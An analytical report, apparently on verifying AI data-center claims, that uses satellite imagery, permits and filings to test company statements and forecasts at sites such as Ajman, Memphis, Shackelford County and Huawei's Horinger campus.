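### Steel structures at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists study by Christina Krawec includes a similar check outside the United States. Krawec compared free and archived satellite images with announcements by Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa. In October 2024, Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. It would be about a tenth of the size that Musk claimed for Colossus 2.

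Khazna stated on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road. Krawec judged the announcement accurate. A free, coarse image can confirm a modest claim like breaking ground if it was taken at the right time.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 showed bare ground at the building's eastern end, where the foundations were unfinished. Krawec concluded that the frame could not have been complete. Images from May and June showed pale slabs, probably concrete, still spreading over the dark foundation layer. On August 22, the metal framework was still only nearing completion, and part of the foundation at the eastern end was exposed.

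The April image was taken 18 days before Khazna's announcement, so it doesn't disprove the claim on its own. The later images are stronger evidence, because a steel frame that was complete in April would still have been there in May. Krawec cautions that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", such as something other than the thin metal supports visible in the images. A photograph from the ground or the contractor's schedule could settle the question.

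She also suggests that the press release was optimistic or timed to make the project look ahead of schedule. Images can't show a motive, and a careless press officer could have written the same sentence.

Khazna's opening date moved as well. In October 2024 the company promised that the site would be "operational by Q3 2025" and completed within 15 months, a slightly later deadline of January 2026. By April 2025 Khazna expected to complete the "initial project phase" in December 2026. The images support the later date, since they show the roof still unfinished in November 2025. But Khazna did not define the initial phase, so the dates it gave in 2024 and 2025 may refer to different milestones.

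### Turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Colossus 1 led to a dispute over what xAI was allowed to have on its land. According to Pallone, xAI had installed at least 16 gas turbines there by June 12, 2024. The Shelby County Health Department said the turbines did not need permits, without explaining which exemption applied. On January 3, 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Photographs taken on March 31 from a plane flying for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35.

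Sources disagree about the permit history. The Federation of American Scientists dates permits for 15 temporary turbines to 2024 and calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of them. Pallone's letter cites the county's permit by number and dates it to July 2, 2025. His account is better documented, and it means that xAI had no permit to exceed when the plane flew over, so the legal question was whether it needed one. However, the letter wrongly dates the rise to 35 turbines to between June 2025 and March 2026, a year too late to fit the photograph.

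The photograph still had an effect. Community groups and the law center wrote to the health department on April 9, nine days after the flight, and xAI began to remove turbines after public complaints. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, showed 12 turbines, within the 15 the county had approved by then. The Federation takes this as proof that xAI had changed its behavior. The image supports that conclusion only for the number of turbines on that day, and could not show whether xAI was meeting the permit's other conditions.

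Southaven, Mississippi, had 18 turbines by August 29, 2025. On September 6, a consultant for the company told the state's environmental regulator that the overall plan was for 17. The total reached 27 in early January and 57 by May 9, 2026. Cleanview counted about 59 in satellite images from mid-May, two more than the apparent total in court records. This is a good result, but it is a fair test only if Cleanview counted before the company's June 15 declaration.

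SemiAnalysis had noticed the Southaven site by asking where Colossus 2 got its power. Its image of the Memphis site showed no substation or turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber had said in May 2025 that there would be no turbines in Memphis, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that this was true. xAI had bought a former power plant across the state border in Southaven and was running power lines from it to the data center. An analyst who checked the statement only against images of Memphis would have confirmed it and missed the power plant.

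The images did not show whether the turbines were legal. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the Southaven turbines. In that case, the company argues that turbines on trailers are "mobile sources" of pollution and can run for up to a year without a permit, which Mississippi's regulator had allowed. Pallone calls this a clear misreading of the law and quotes a January 2026 rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency says it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources.

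The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the agency found xAI in violation, but the passage Pallone quotes is about turbines in general. In June, the Justice Department asked to intervene and have the case dismissed, arguing that the suit threatened AI innovation and national security. By then, Mississippi had issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines, which are separate from the temporary ones.

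B, the state in the earlier example that wants to check a rival's notification, would recognize this kind of dispute, in which both sides may accept that there are 57 machines in a field but disagree about whether the agreement covers them. SpaceX evidently expects to keep using mobile turbines. According to The Decoder, it plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones, and acknowledges that an injunction or a revoked permit could harm its AI business.

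### Why these claims could be checked

In each case the analysts knew the address and were looking for large objects outdoors. Khazna's announcements had dates, so Krawec could choose images from just before and after them. Analysts could compare the number of turbines in xAI's permit application directly with the number visible in a photograph. Musk's claim was less precise, but a gigawatt of computing needs so much cooling equipment that Epoch AI could reject every reasonable reading of the claim as applied to Colossus 2 alone.

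The checks were weaker where the company had left a term or a starting point undefined. For example, SpaceX reports that it brought the first Colossus 2 cluster online in 91 days. xAI bought the site on March 7, 2025, and Epoch AI believes the cluster was running on October 19, 226 days later. SpaceX may have counted from a later milestone, such as the arrival of the first racks, and analysts can't use images to disprove the claim without a start date.

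How quickly a claim was checked depended on whether someone was already watching the site. Epoch AI was tracking Colossus 2 and could answer Musk in two days. The law center had to arrange a flight, but its findings reached the county in little more than a week. Krawec's study came out at least eleven months after the announcement about steel structures, when the building already had a roof. The images she used were available much earlier, so a government that needed an answer in April 2025 could have had a useful one by the end of May.

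Musk and Khazna also overstated what they had, which is the kind of false or doubtful claim that images are best at exposing. Missing coolers and bare foundations are hard to explain away. A state that wanted to hide its AI capacity would instead declare too little. If it declared 300 MW and an analyst saw cooling for 500 MW, it could reply that the extra coolers were spares or meant for a later expansion.

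The Memphis turbines come closest to that problem of these cases, because xAI had more turbines on the site than it had applied for. They could be counted from the photograph because they all stood in the open. Extra chips inside an existing hall would have been much harder to find, as the gap between SpaceX's March figure and Epoch AI's April figure suggests.

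## Forecasts of completion dates and the 2026 dispute over delays

A notification can also concern the future. State A might tell State B in January that a 1,000 MW data center will begin operating in September. B would want to know whether that date is plausible and, if September passes without a working site, whether to worry. Outside analysts routinely forecast completion dates for investors. In 2026, three firms published seemingly contradictory figures on how much of that year's American data center construction was running late.

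### Three figures for one year

The data firm Sightline Climate published first. According to Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches Powerstack newsletter* (2026), it was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 projects worldwide, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Since construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 capacity to be unfinished at the end of the year. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report that about 5 of the 12 GW due in the United States was under construction.

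Two weeks later, the Financial Times used SynMax data to report that almost 40 percent of US data center projects due in 2026 risked running more than three months late. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations in satellite images and checks them against permits, company statements and interviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). But OpenAI said its program was on schedule, and Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time.

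Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied for SemiAnalysis in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They reported that the firm's forecast of the capacity hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. The forecast for colocation, space that developers build and rent to others, had changed by less than 5 percent. They blamed the alarming numbers on AI-written forecasts based on unchecked announcements, but they infer this from Sightline's results and do not show how Sightline built its dataset.

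The argument continued after the reply. In late July, Network World ran the headline "Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed."

### How one set of sites gives both answers

Much of the gap arises because the firms measure delays against different dates. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) compares a project's visible progress with the date its company gave investors, or with the date listed by IIR Energy, an industry database that works with SynMax. SemiAnalysis compares its current forecast with its earlier one, so it has nothing to revise when a developer misses a date that SemiAnalysis never believed.

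Take ten invented sites, all of which their developers have announced for 2026.

| Sites | Capacity of each (MW) | Forecaster's date in January | Forecaster's date in June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six, by experienced builders | 300 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Three, by newcomers | 100 | 2028 | 2028 |
| One, by a newcomer | 20 | 2026 | 2027 |

If the June dates are right, four of the ten projects will miss their announced dates, and a journalist can correctly write that 40 percent are late. Those four projects account for 320 of the 2,120 MW announced, or 15 percent. The forecaster's estimate for the end of the year fell from 1,820 MW in January to 1,800 MW in June, a change of 1.1 percent.

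Real lists contain many sites like the three the forecaster moved to 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a 5 GW project whose developer said 300 MW would start in 2026. They found no physical progress in satellite images and little on the developer's website apart from a contact button. Another developer, Cloudburst, promised 50 MW in 2026 as the first part of a 1.2 GW site in Texas, but some public estimates wrongly list all 1.2 GW as due that year. Analysts who include such projects will find far more delays than those who leave them out.

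Sightline and SemiAnalysis may also differ in what they count as "under construction". Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, but SemiAnalysis does not say whether that figure leaves out sites due later. If it includes them, both figures could be correct.

Bloomberg's fraction may also combine a worldwide figure with a US one. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) describes Sightline's 5 GW as worldwide, though "primarily in the U.S.", while the 12 GW covers the United States alone. KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) reports that about one-third of the US total had broken ground, which would be 4 GW of the 12 GW if that share refers to capacity.

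Capacity can also grow rapidly while projects run late. If half of Sightline's 16 GW arrived on time, 2026 would still add 8 GW, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025. A Sightline analyst told Axios that the company expected 2026 to set a record (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Headlines that half the capacity had been "canceled" greatly overstated Sightline's findings.

In September 2025, SynMax had a list of projects, totaling 11 GW, that IIR Energy expected to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that capacity opened on time, according to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, but projects that were not on the September list added another 5.3 GW. SynMax gives the total as 10 GW, although the two parts add up to 10.8 GW. A forecast of 11 GW for the whole market would therefore have been nearly right, even though half the capacity on the list was late.

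SemiAnalysis is right that announcements are a poor baseline for forecasting total capacity. However, its 1 percent figure doesn't show that SynMax was wrong about individual projects, and a forecast can stay stable for six months and still be wrong. For B, the announced date is the better baseline, because B wants to know whether A will do what it said it would do at a particular site.

### Shackelford County

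The Financial Times' main example was a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, near Stargate Abilene. The developer Vantage is constructing ten buildings there with 1.4 GW of IT power, and Oracle will equip them for OpenAI. The first was due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots and construction on only one. SynMax expected the first building to be finished in December at the earliest, and the timelines of comparable projects suggested late 2027, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026).

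Two other groups examined the site within days. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, which uses Vantage's name for the campus, reports vertical construction on five buildings on April 13 and foundations for two more. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists steel frames going up for three buildings on April 14. Progress after SynMax's images could explain differences from its findings, but not a drop from five buildings to three in a day. The groups must have interpreted the images differently or defined construction differently.

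Their forecasts differed as well. Cleanview extrapolated from Abilene, where the first phase went live 15 months after construction began and 12 months after the first building looked like Shackelford's did in April. It therefore expected first power at Shackelford between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Epoch AI took the first building's completion date, February 15, 2027, from a Texas state filing and added six months for fitting out and testing, which gave August 15, 2027.

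Oracle's claim to be on time is hard to test because the target is ambiguous. Vantage had promised the first building for late 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains that this is when Vantage hands the building to its tenant, not when the computers are fully running. Vantage could meet its date and OpenAI could still wait until mid-2027 for the computers to be fully running. The date in the state filing suggests that even the handover may slip by some weeks, unless Vantage hands over the building unfinished.

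The most recent account, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026), was published on November 20 and describes construction as well underway in an image from October 18. On November 19, the site's power supplier received a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW. An earlier permit covered 709 MW, enough for three buildings at roughly 200 MW of total facility power each, so the wait for the larger permit need not have delayed the first building.

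Thomas does not report that any building is operating. If the deadline was the end of 2026, nobody can say until the end of March 2027 whether the first building is more than three months late, so the Financial Times' best-known example is still an unresolved forecast.

### When five sites would pass a gigawatt

Epoch AI has made forecasts that are easier to score. In November 2025, it named five American sites likely to pass 1 GW of total facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. Its later histories of the sites mostly give IT power. To convert these figures to total facility power, the table uses Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2, and its estimate of 147 MW per building for Abilene. For Fayetteville, which Epoch AI now calls Fairwater Atlanta, and for Prometheus, a Meta site in Ohio, the result is the same with a PUE of 1.2 or 1.4.

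| Site | Forecast (2026) | Passed 1 GW, on later evidence | Yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle | January | About March 23 | Epoch AI's own estimate only |
| Colossus 2 | February | Between April 6 and June 15, or by March 31 if idle chips count | Epoch AI's estimate, partly based on SpaceX's filing |
| Fayetteville | March, "borderline" | Not by late November | Epoch AI's own estimate only |
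| Prometheus | May | Not by late November | Epoch AI's own estimate, partly based on drone video |
| Stargate Abilene | July | Between September 10 and November 1 | Oracle's disclosure for the first date, Epoch AI's estimate for the second |

On this evidence, Epoch AI's forecasts were too early every time, by about two months at New Carlisle and at least six at Prometheus. Epoch AI based them partly on schedules in permit applications, so they may have reflected some of the builders' optimism.

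Abilene is the only site where Epoch AI's forecast can be checked against figures that clearly come from another source. Oracle had delivered six buildings there by September 10, totaling about 880 MW, so the site had not yet reached 1 GW and Epoch AI's forecast date was at least six weeks too early. That is still a good result for a forecast made eight months ahead. In April, SynMax had described Abilene as the only OpenAI site on track, which is consistent with a delay of less than three months.

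At New Carlisle, the score mostly compares one Epoch AI estimate with another. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at 626 MW of IT power in February and 910 MW from March 23. The increase comes from five buildings that Epoch AI assumed were operating by then, based on how long earlier buildings had taken. The only company statement in the timeline is from October 2025, when the head of Amazon Web Services said about 500,000 chips were running there. That is consistent with the first seven buildings but does not show when the site passed 1 GW.

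Epoch AI has since lowered the Prometheus estimates used to check the forecast. In June 2026, its *Largest data center compute* put the site at 760,000 H100e as of late May, and *Map & projects*, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's data, listed 631 MW. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 H100e and 368 MW for May. The earlier figures imply 760 to 880 MW of total facility power, not far from the forecast's target, while the revised figures imply only 440 to 515 MW.

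The newer history is better supported. Meta houses many of the chips in weatherproof tents, and an infrared drone video from August 31 showed bright roof vents on four of the six tents (67 percent) next to one power plant. The video also suggested that about 69 percent of that plant's turbine capacity was running, which is consistent with the share of tents with bright vents.

A site can also miss a power threshold because the analyst misjudged its size. Epoch AI listed Fayetteville at 636 MW of IT power in June, and its *Data Centers* gives the same figure in late November. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that is 760 to 890 MW in total. Since the figure had not changed in five months, the most likely explanation is that the finished site was smaller than Epoch AI had expected. Prometheus may involve both kinds of error. In January, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data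 Centers* (2026) reported an Epoch AI forecast of more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, well above what the site's current IT power implies.

American companies with strong incentives to hurry have missed dates by two or three months, so B would have little reason to suspect deception if A's data center were that late. A notification that gave a start date would need to allow a margin of at least a few months or include a duty to report schedule changes.

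### The firms' own accounts of their accuracy

SynMax and SemiAnalysis chose which of their successes to advertise, so these examples do not show how often the firms are right, though some are convincing.

Core Scientific had promised that by the end of 2025 it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. An image of Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, from October 29 showed several buildings without chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay before CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results. Missing chillers two months before the deadline were strong evidence of a delay, and another analyst with the same image would probably have concluded the same.

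The evidence is similar at a 300 MW site in New Jersey that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025, DataOne planned to have 100 MW ready by the end of the year. On December 15, builders were still installing the second batch of chillers, and SemiAnalysis estimated that only about 25 MW was running. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* also cites the Nebius site as proof of SynMax's accuracy. Every firm can list a conspicuous delay among its successes, so such a delay does little to show which firm is better.

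The CoreWeave example is weaker. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that SemiAnalysis had "successfully predicted" 1.7 GW of active power at CoreWeave by the end of 2026, and they noted that this figure exactly matched the company's own guidance. But the year was only half over, so the match was not yet evidence that either forecast was right.

SynMax has published something closer to a proper test, using its September 8, 2025 list of 168 projects. It had predicted an earliest, a median and a latest completion date for each. Twelve projects, totaling 2.2 GW, had official dates before SynMax's earliest date. Eleven of them missed their official dates, and the exception was a 30 MW site. Another 39 projects had official dates between SynMax's earliest and median dates, and 31 of those missed them.

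These results are good compared with a simple baseline. Half the capacity on the list was late, so predicting that every project would be late would have been right for half the megawatts. SynMax was right about 99 percent of the capacity in the group of 12 projects and 79 percent in the group of 39. For a broader group of 100 projects, the figure in its table is 69 percent, but accuracy in the text is "near 50%" at the median date. The two figures can be reconciled if the 100 projects include the 51 in the smaller groups, because 24 of the remaining 49, about half, were late.

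The test has several weaknesses. It measures whether SynMax recognized dates that would slip, not how accurate its predicted dates were. SynMax forecasts when construction will finish but compares these forecasts with reported start-up dates, which are usually accurate only to the quarter. SynMax had also published the results by June 19, before the June 30 cutoff. Only its customers can look up the 168 projects.

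### What a fair scorecard would need

A fair scorecard would cover every project on a list that the forecaster fixes and publishes in advance, as SynMax did for its clients, including any projects that are later canceled. Projects found later would get a separate count. Each forecast would name a site, a quantity and an event, such as 100 MW of IT power in operation, and give a range of dates and a probability. Old forecasts must stay available, because Epoch AI's changes to its Prometheus forecast show how much a revision can alter the score.

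Someone other than the forecaster should then determine what happened, using company filings or meter readings where possible. The forecaster should also have to beat a simple rule, such as adding the average past delay to every announced date. Sightline found that 26 percent of 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed, according to Latitude Media, so a forecaster could have been right about 74 percent of them by predicting that every project would be on time.

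Such a scorecard could include forecasts for OpenAI's Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that the campus would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. In April, Epoch AI had projected that the whole site would be complete by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis expects no power there before 2029, because the site needs a new gas pipeline. In March, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Satellite images would show progress on the foundations, but not that the pipeline lacks permission.

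## Huawei's Horinger site: assessing a Chinese data center from abroad

Analysts can study American data centers through permits, lawsuits and investor calls, but they have much less to work with when studying Chinese sites from abroad. The best test so far of what they can learn is an American study of a Huawei campus in Horinger New Area, a development zone on the edge of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI that the campus was running chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This is the nearest thing yet to the United States or China publicly checking the other's AI capacity, although Epoch AI is a private group and China had not declared anything for it to check.

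### From rooftops to chips

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, broke ground at Horinger on October 8, 2023. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported an area of 398 hectares and a planned capacity of more than a million servers. Satellite images now show three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings.

Cottier and Bye first had to decide which buildings hold AI chips. In the North zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the roof next to it has no visible cooling. Roofs in the other two zones have far more. Modern AI servers tend to be over ten times as power-dense as the industry average and so need more cooling, which is why Cottier and Bye left out the North zone. This is reasonable because the buildings in all three zones share an owner, design and climate, although some AI data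 centers elsewhere, such as Amazon's, have no visible cooling. The North zone may still hold a modest number of AI chips.

That left four apparently complete buildings, which could support 286 MW of IT power in total if full, according to the cooling model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, multiplies capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across Horinger New Area. It also excludes one building from the current total because it had shown no sign of operating. The result is 170 MW, so quoting 286 MW would overstate the site's current power by two thirds.

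| Building | Zone | Operating by | IT power (MW) | Capacity (thousand H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | West | June 11, 2025 | 42 | 19 |
| 4 | South | May 12, 2026 | 45 | 22 |
| 5 | South | August 18, 2026 | 83 | 40 |
| 2 | West | December 22, 2026 (projected) | 46 | 23 |

Building 5 has almost twice the power of any other building, though they all look similar. Presumably it has more or larger cooling units.

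Cottier and Bye inferred which chips are inside from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. On that basis, the first building has both Huawei's Ascend 910B and its newer 910C, and the others have only the 910C. The three working buildings would hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs provide nearly all of the 81,000 H100e.

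As a plausibility check, Cottier and Bye note that the site would have used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold. This shows that the number is possible but doesn't corroborate it, because the calculation already used the same sales estimates.

### Water vapor and moving fans

To tell whether the buildings were in use, Epoch AI looked for signs that the cooling was running. An image from March 5, 2026, appears to show condensed water vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers. It shows none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it, and Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet fully running. Vapor is easiest to see in cold air, so its absence from a July image would be much weaker evidence that the cooling was off.

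The other sign was that several cooling fans had "ghosts", faint copies of their blades in different colors. Many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, and software then combines the three pictures. Stationary objects such as roofs look normal in the combined image, but a moving object leaves separate colored copies because it is in a different place in each picture. Upstream Tech's *Strange sightings in satellite imagery* shows an airplane repeated in different colors. A fan's blades turn in place, so their colored copies appear inside the fan's circle.

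If a fan turns twice a second and the satellite records the colors a tenth of a second apart, each blade moves 72 degrees between one color and the next. A fan with four blades will show colored copies of its blades, or ghosts, at several angles. A fan with five blades would look still, because each blade would have moved to where the next one had been. Ghosts are therefore good evidence that a fan is turning, but a fan without them may be turning too.

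A turning fan or a warm heat exchanger may only mean that the operator is testing the cooling, and wind can turn an idle fan. Epoch AI reduced the risk of misreading these signs by also requiring a finished exterior, and at Building 4 it noted cars parked in front. Together, the signs make it likely that all three buildings were in use, but they don't show how heavily.

The images also leave the starting dates vague, as they do at Google's Omaha site. Building 5 was unfinished on May 12 and running by August 18. Epoch AI's history of the site uses seven high-resolution images, and the latest was 12 weeks old when the study came out.

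### What makes the interval so wide

Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the upper bound is almost four times the lower. To show which steps matter most, the table lists the totals that result from changing one assumption at a time, calculated from Epoch AI's published figures.

| Changed assumption | Capacity (thousand H100e) |
| --- | --- |
| Real cooling capacity is half or twice the estimate | 41 or 162 |
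| IT power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 | 58 or 113 |
| Building 5 is not yet in service | 41 |
| Every rack in the three buildings is in use | 107 |
| The site gets as many H100e from a megawatt as Epoch AI assumes at Ulanqab | 95 |

Estimating power from cooling equipment is probably the largest source of uncertainty. In the worst case, the cooling model alone could produce a range about as wide as the estimate's whole interval. Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4, covers sites where the group often also has permits or company statements. The Horinger estimate depends much more on what is visible on the roofs.

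Whether Building 5 is in service matters almost as much, because it accounts for half of the estimated capacity. The type of chip is easier to infer than at most sites, since Huawei makes its own and US export controls limit what it could buy from Nvidia.

The 76 percent discount is an average for the whole New Area, and one campus could easily differ. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, has a data center in the same area. Inner Mongolia Daily's *【弘扬蒙古马精神】从"中国云谷"到"绿色算力高地"* (2026) reports that 23,400 of its 28,900 racks, or 81 percent, had equipment in August. Huawei's cloud chief, Zhou Yuefeng, told the news site The Paper in September that chips were scarce and some customers' demand remained unmet (*华为发布全球首个3D数据中心*, 2026). Huawei may therefore be filling its racks as fast as it can make chips, or it may have finished halls that still lack chips.

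### Substitutes for American permits

China has several partial substitutes, most of them in Chinese, for the air quality permits that Epoch AI uses in the United States. Some are quite reliable, but usually cover only one aspect of a site.

Local government notices are most useful for dates. Around September 23, a local authority announced that Building 2 at Horinger had finished its "completion acceptance filing", an administrative step before opening. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers and arrived at December 22. Officials have little reason to invent such a filing. Investment news deserves more caution, because local officials like to show that they attract business. Gao Zhihua's *和林格尔新区四个智算项目集中开工 总投资152亿元* (2026), a typical local news report, covers four new data centers in Horinger New Area. It gives the investment (15.2 billion yuan), the land and the floor area, but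 no power capacity or number of chips. An analyst could use it to decide where to point a satellite, but not to estimate computing capacity.

The nearest equivalent to an American permit is the environmental report for a data center's substation. Envision's 2025 report for a substation at its AI park in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, gives the coordinates to within a few centimeters. Other such documents also give electrical capacity. In *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), the environmental bureau of Datong, a city in neighboring Shanxi province, approved a substation for the second phase of a computing center. The substation will have three transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes each, two in use and one in reserve, so in normal operation it can deliver at most about 300 MW. An analyst could compare that limit with an estimate based on cooling equipment.

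Companies write these reports for Chinese regulators, who can blacklist a firm for false statements, so the technical details deserve a good deal of trust. But the government can still decide what becomes public. Li, Jiang and colleagues' *贵安华为云数据中心高端园A4地块220kV变电站工程* (2024), a report on a substation for another Huawei campus, includes a pledge from the firm that prepared it that the information is accurate and involves no state secrets. A site the government considered secret would presumably have no public report. Even for ordinary sites, the public version may omit details. One from July 2026, the developer Zhongyun Zhigu's *中联绿色大数据产业基地三期220kV变电站项目* (2026), names the industrial park but not the coordinates.

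Epoch AI does not list a substation report among its main types of evidence for Horinger. Such a report could narrow the interval considerably, because it would put a limit on estimates of the site's power without relying on interpretation of roof images.

Procurement records are the best source for chip counts. In August, China Mobile published the results of a tender for its Hohhot center. The latest round covered 3,840 AI chips, and two rounds together covered more than 10,000 chips for 3.35 billion yuan, according to the technology site Kuai Keji's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). Contract figures are much firmer than a plan, but they show what China Mobile bought, not what it has installed. Huawei doesn't need a public tender to put its own chips in its own buildings, so this kind of evidence is missing at Horinger.

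Huawei has disclosed only some of the missing information. At a launch event on September 15, it presented a new multi-story design in which one building supports 168 MW and a cluster of 100,000 Ascend chips. It did not say whether 168 MW meant IT power or total facility power. *华为推出全球首个3D数据中心* (2026), from the overseas Chinese site Huaqiao Wang, reports that Huawei said it was constructing such buildings at scale in Horinger and two other places. Epoch AI expects a sixth Horinger building, with room for a reported 100,000 chips, to open in early 2028. It estimates the building's IT power at 135 MW after the discount for empty racks.

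### Official totals for Hohhot

Chinese media regularly publish Hohhot's total computing capacity, which includes Horinger's, in units of P (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second). The total was more than 125,000 P in June, according to Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026), and Inner Mongolia Daily gave 150,000 P in August. By early December it had reached 211,000 P, according to People's Daily's *呼和浩特深耕绿色算力新赛道* (2026).

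None of these articles states the numerical precision, and AI chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives China's official national total at 16-bit precision, so Hohhot probably uses the same convention. Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100e equals 160,000 P at 8-bit precision and about 80,000 P at 16-bit. If the city's figures are at 16-bit, Huawei's three buildings had a little over half of the city's August total, a large but possible share. If they are at 8-bit, the estimate for the three buildings exceeds the total for the whole city, so either Epoch AI's estimate must be too high or the city's total must be incomplete.

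If the official figures are for 16-bit computation, they would also rule out the top of Epoch AI's interval. China Mobile's data center accounted for about 20,000 of the 150,000 P in August, which leaves 130,000 P for everyone else, or about 131,000 H100e. That is a little below the interval's upper limit of 141,000.

The growth in the totals fits less well. Building 5 alone should have added about 40,000 P at 16-bit precision, but the city's total rose by only 25,000 P between June and August, then by another 61,000 P by December. The city may have counted Building 5 late, or many of its chips may have arrived after August. The estimate for the building could also be too high.

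These official figures are too inconsistent to serve as ground truth. Xinhua and People's Daily both describe a China Mobile computing center in Hohhot with about 20,000 chips, more than 89 percent of them Chinese. Xinhua puts its capacity at 6,700 P and People's Daily at more than 20,000 P. Inner Mongolia Daily gives nearly the same higher figure for China Mobile's whole data center campus, so People's Daily may have reported the campus total as the center's capacity. The higher figure would require each chip to be about a third faster than a 910C at 16-bit precision.

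Estimates for the whole country vary even more. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis article by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), found that published figures for China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. Its own total, from more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW.

By early December 2026, independent Chinese analysts appear to have published no estimate of the Horinger campus and no comparable study of an American data center. A study of an American site would be easier than Epoch AI's, since American permits and company filings are often public. Without one, the Chinese government would have to accept American findings about Chinese sites while no Chinese group studied American ones.

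### Ulanqab, where the tenant is uncertain

The data center company VNET runs a campus at Ulanqab that may be larger than Huawei's. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts it at 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, and lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as the "speculative" owner and user of the chips. Unlike VNET, which builds space for others, Huawei owns the Horinger campus and makes the chips. According to Everlyn and colleagues, the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers does not file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies. An analyst therefore can't wait for a disclosure like the one Oracle made about Abilene.

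The evidence that Ulanqab is operating is also weaker. Epoch AI doesn't mention vapor or fan ghosts in its timeline for the site, and assumes that each building starts operating three months after its structure is complete. The timeline also doesn't mention a discount for empty racks. Applying Horinger's 76 percent would reduce Ulanqab's capacity from 123,000 to about 93,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye write that Ulanqab is likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which fits the lower figure better.

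A few American analysts have been inside another campus in Ulanqab, Envision's Galaxy site, which a SemiAnalysis team toured in September. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) reports a first phase of 120 MW and plans for up to 800 MW of IT capacity. It describes the tenants only as two internet giants. A visit can reveal much more than a satellite image, but the owner decides who comes in and what they see.

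The visit also helps check an announcement. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported in August that the park had been "completed and put into operation", with a planned total of 2 GW. A month later, SemiAnalysis found that everything beyond the first phase was still under active construction. Cooling and power losses can't explain the gap between 800 MW and 2 GW, so Envision was probably counting a wider area or later phases.

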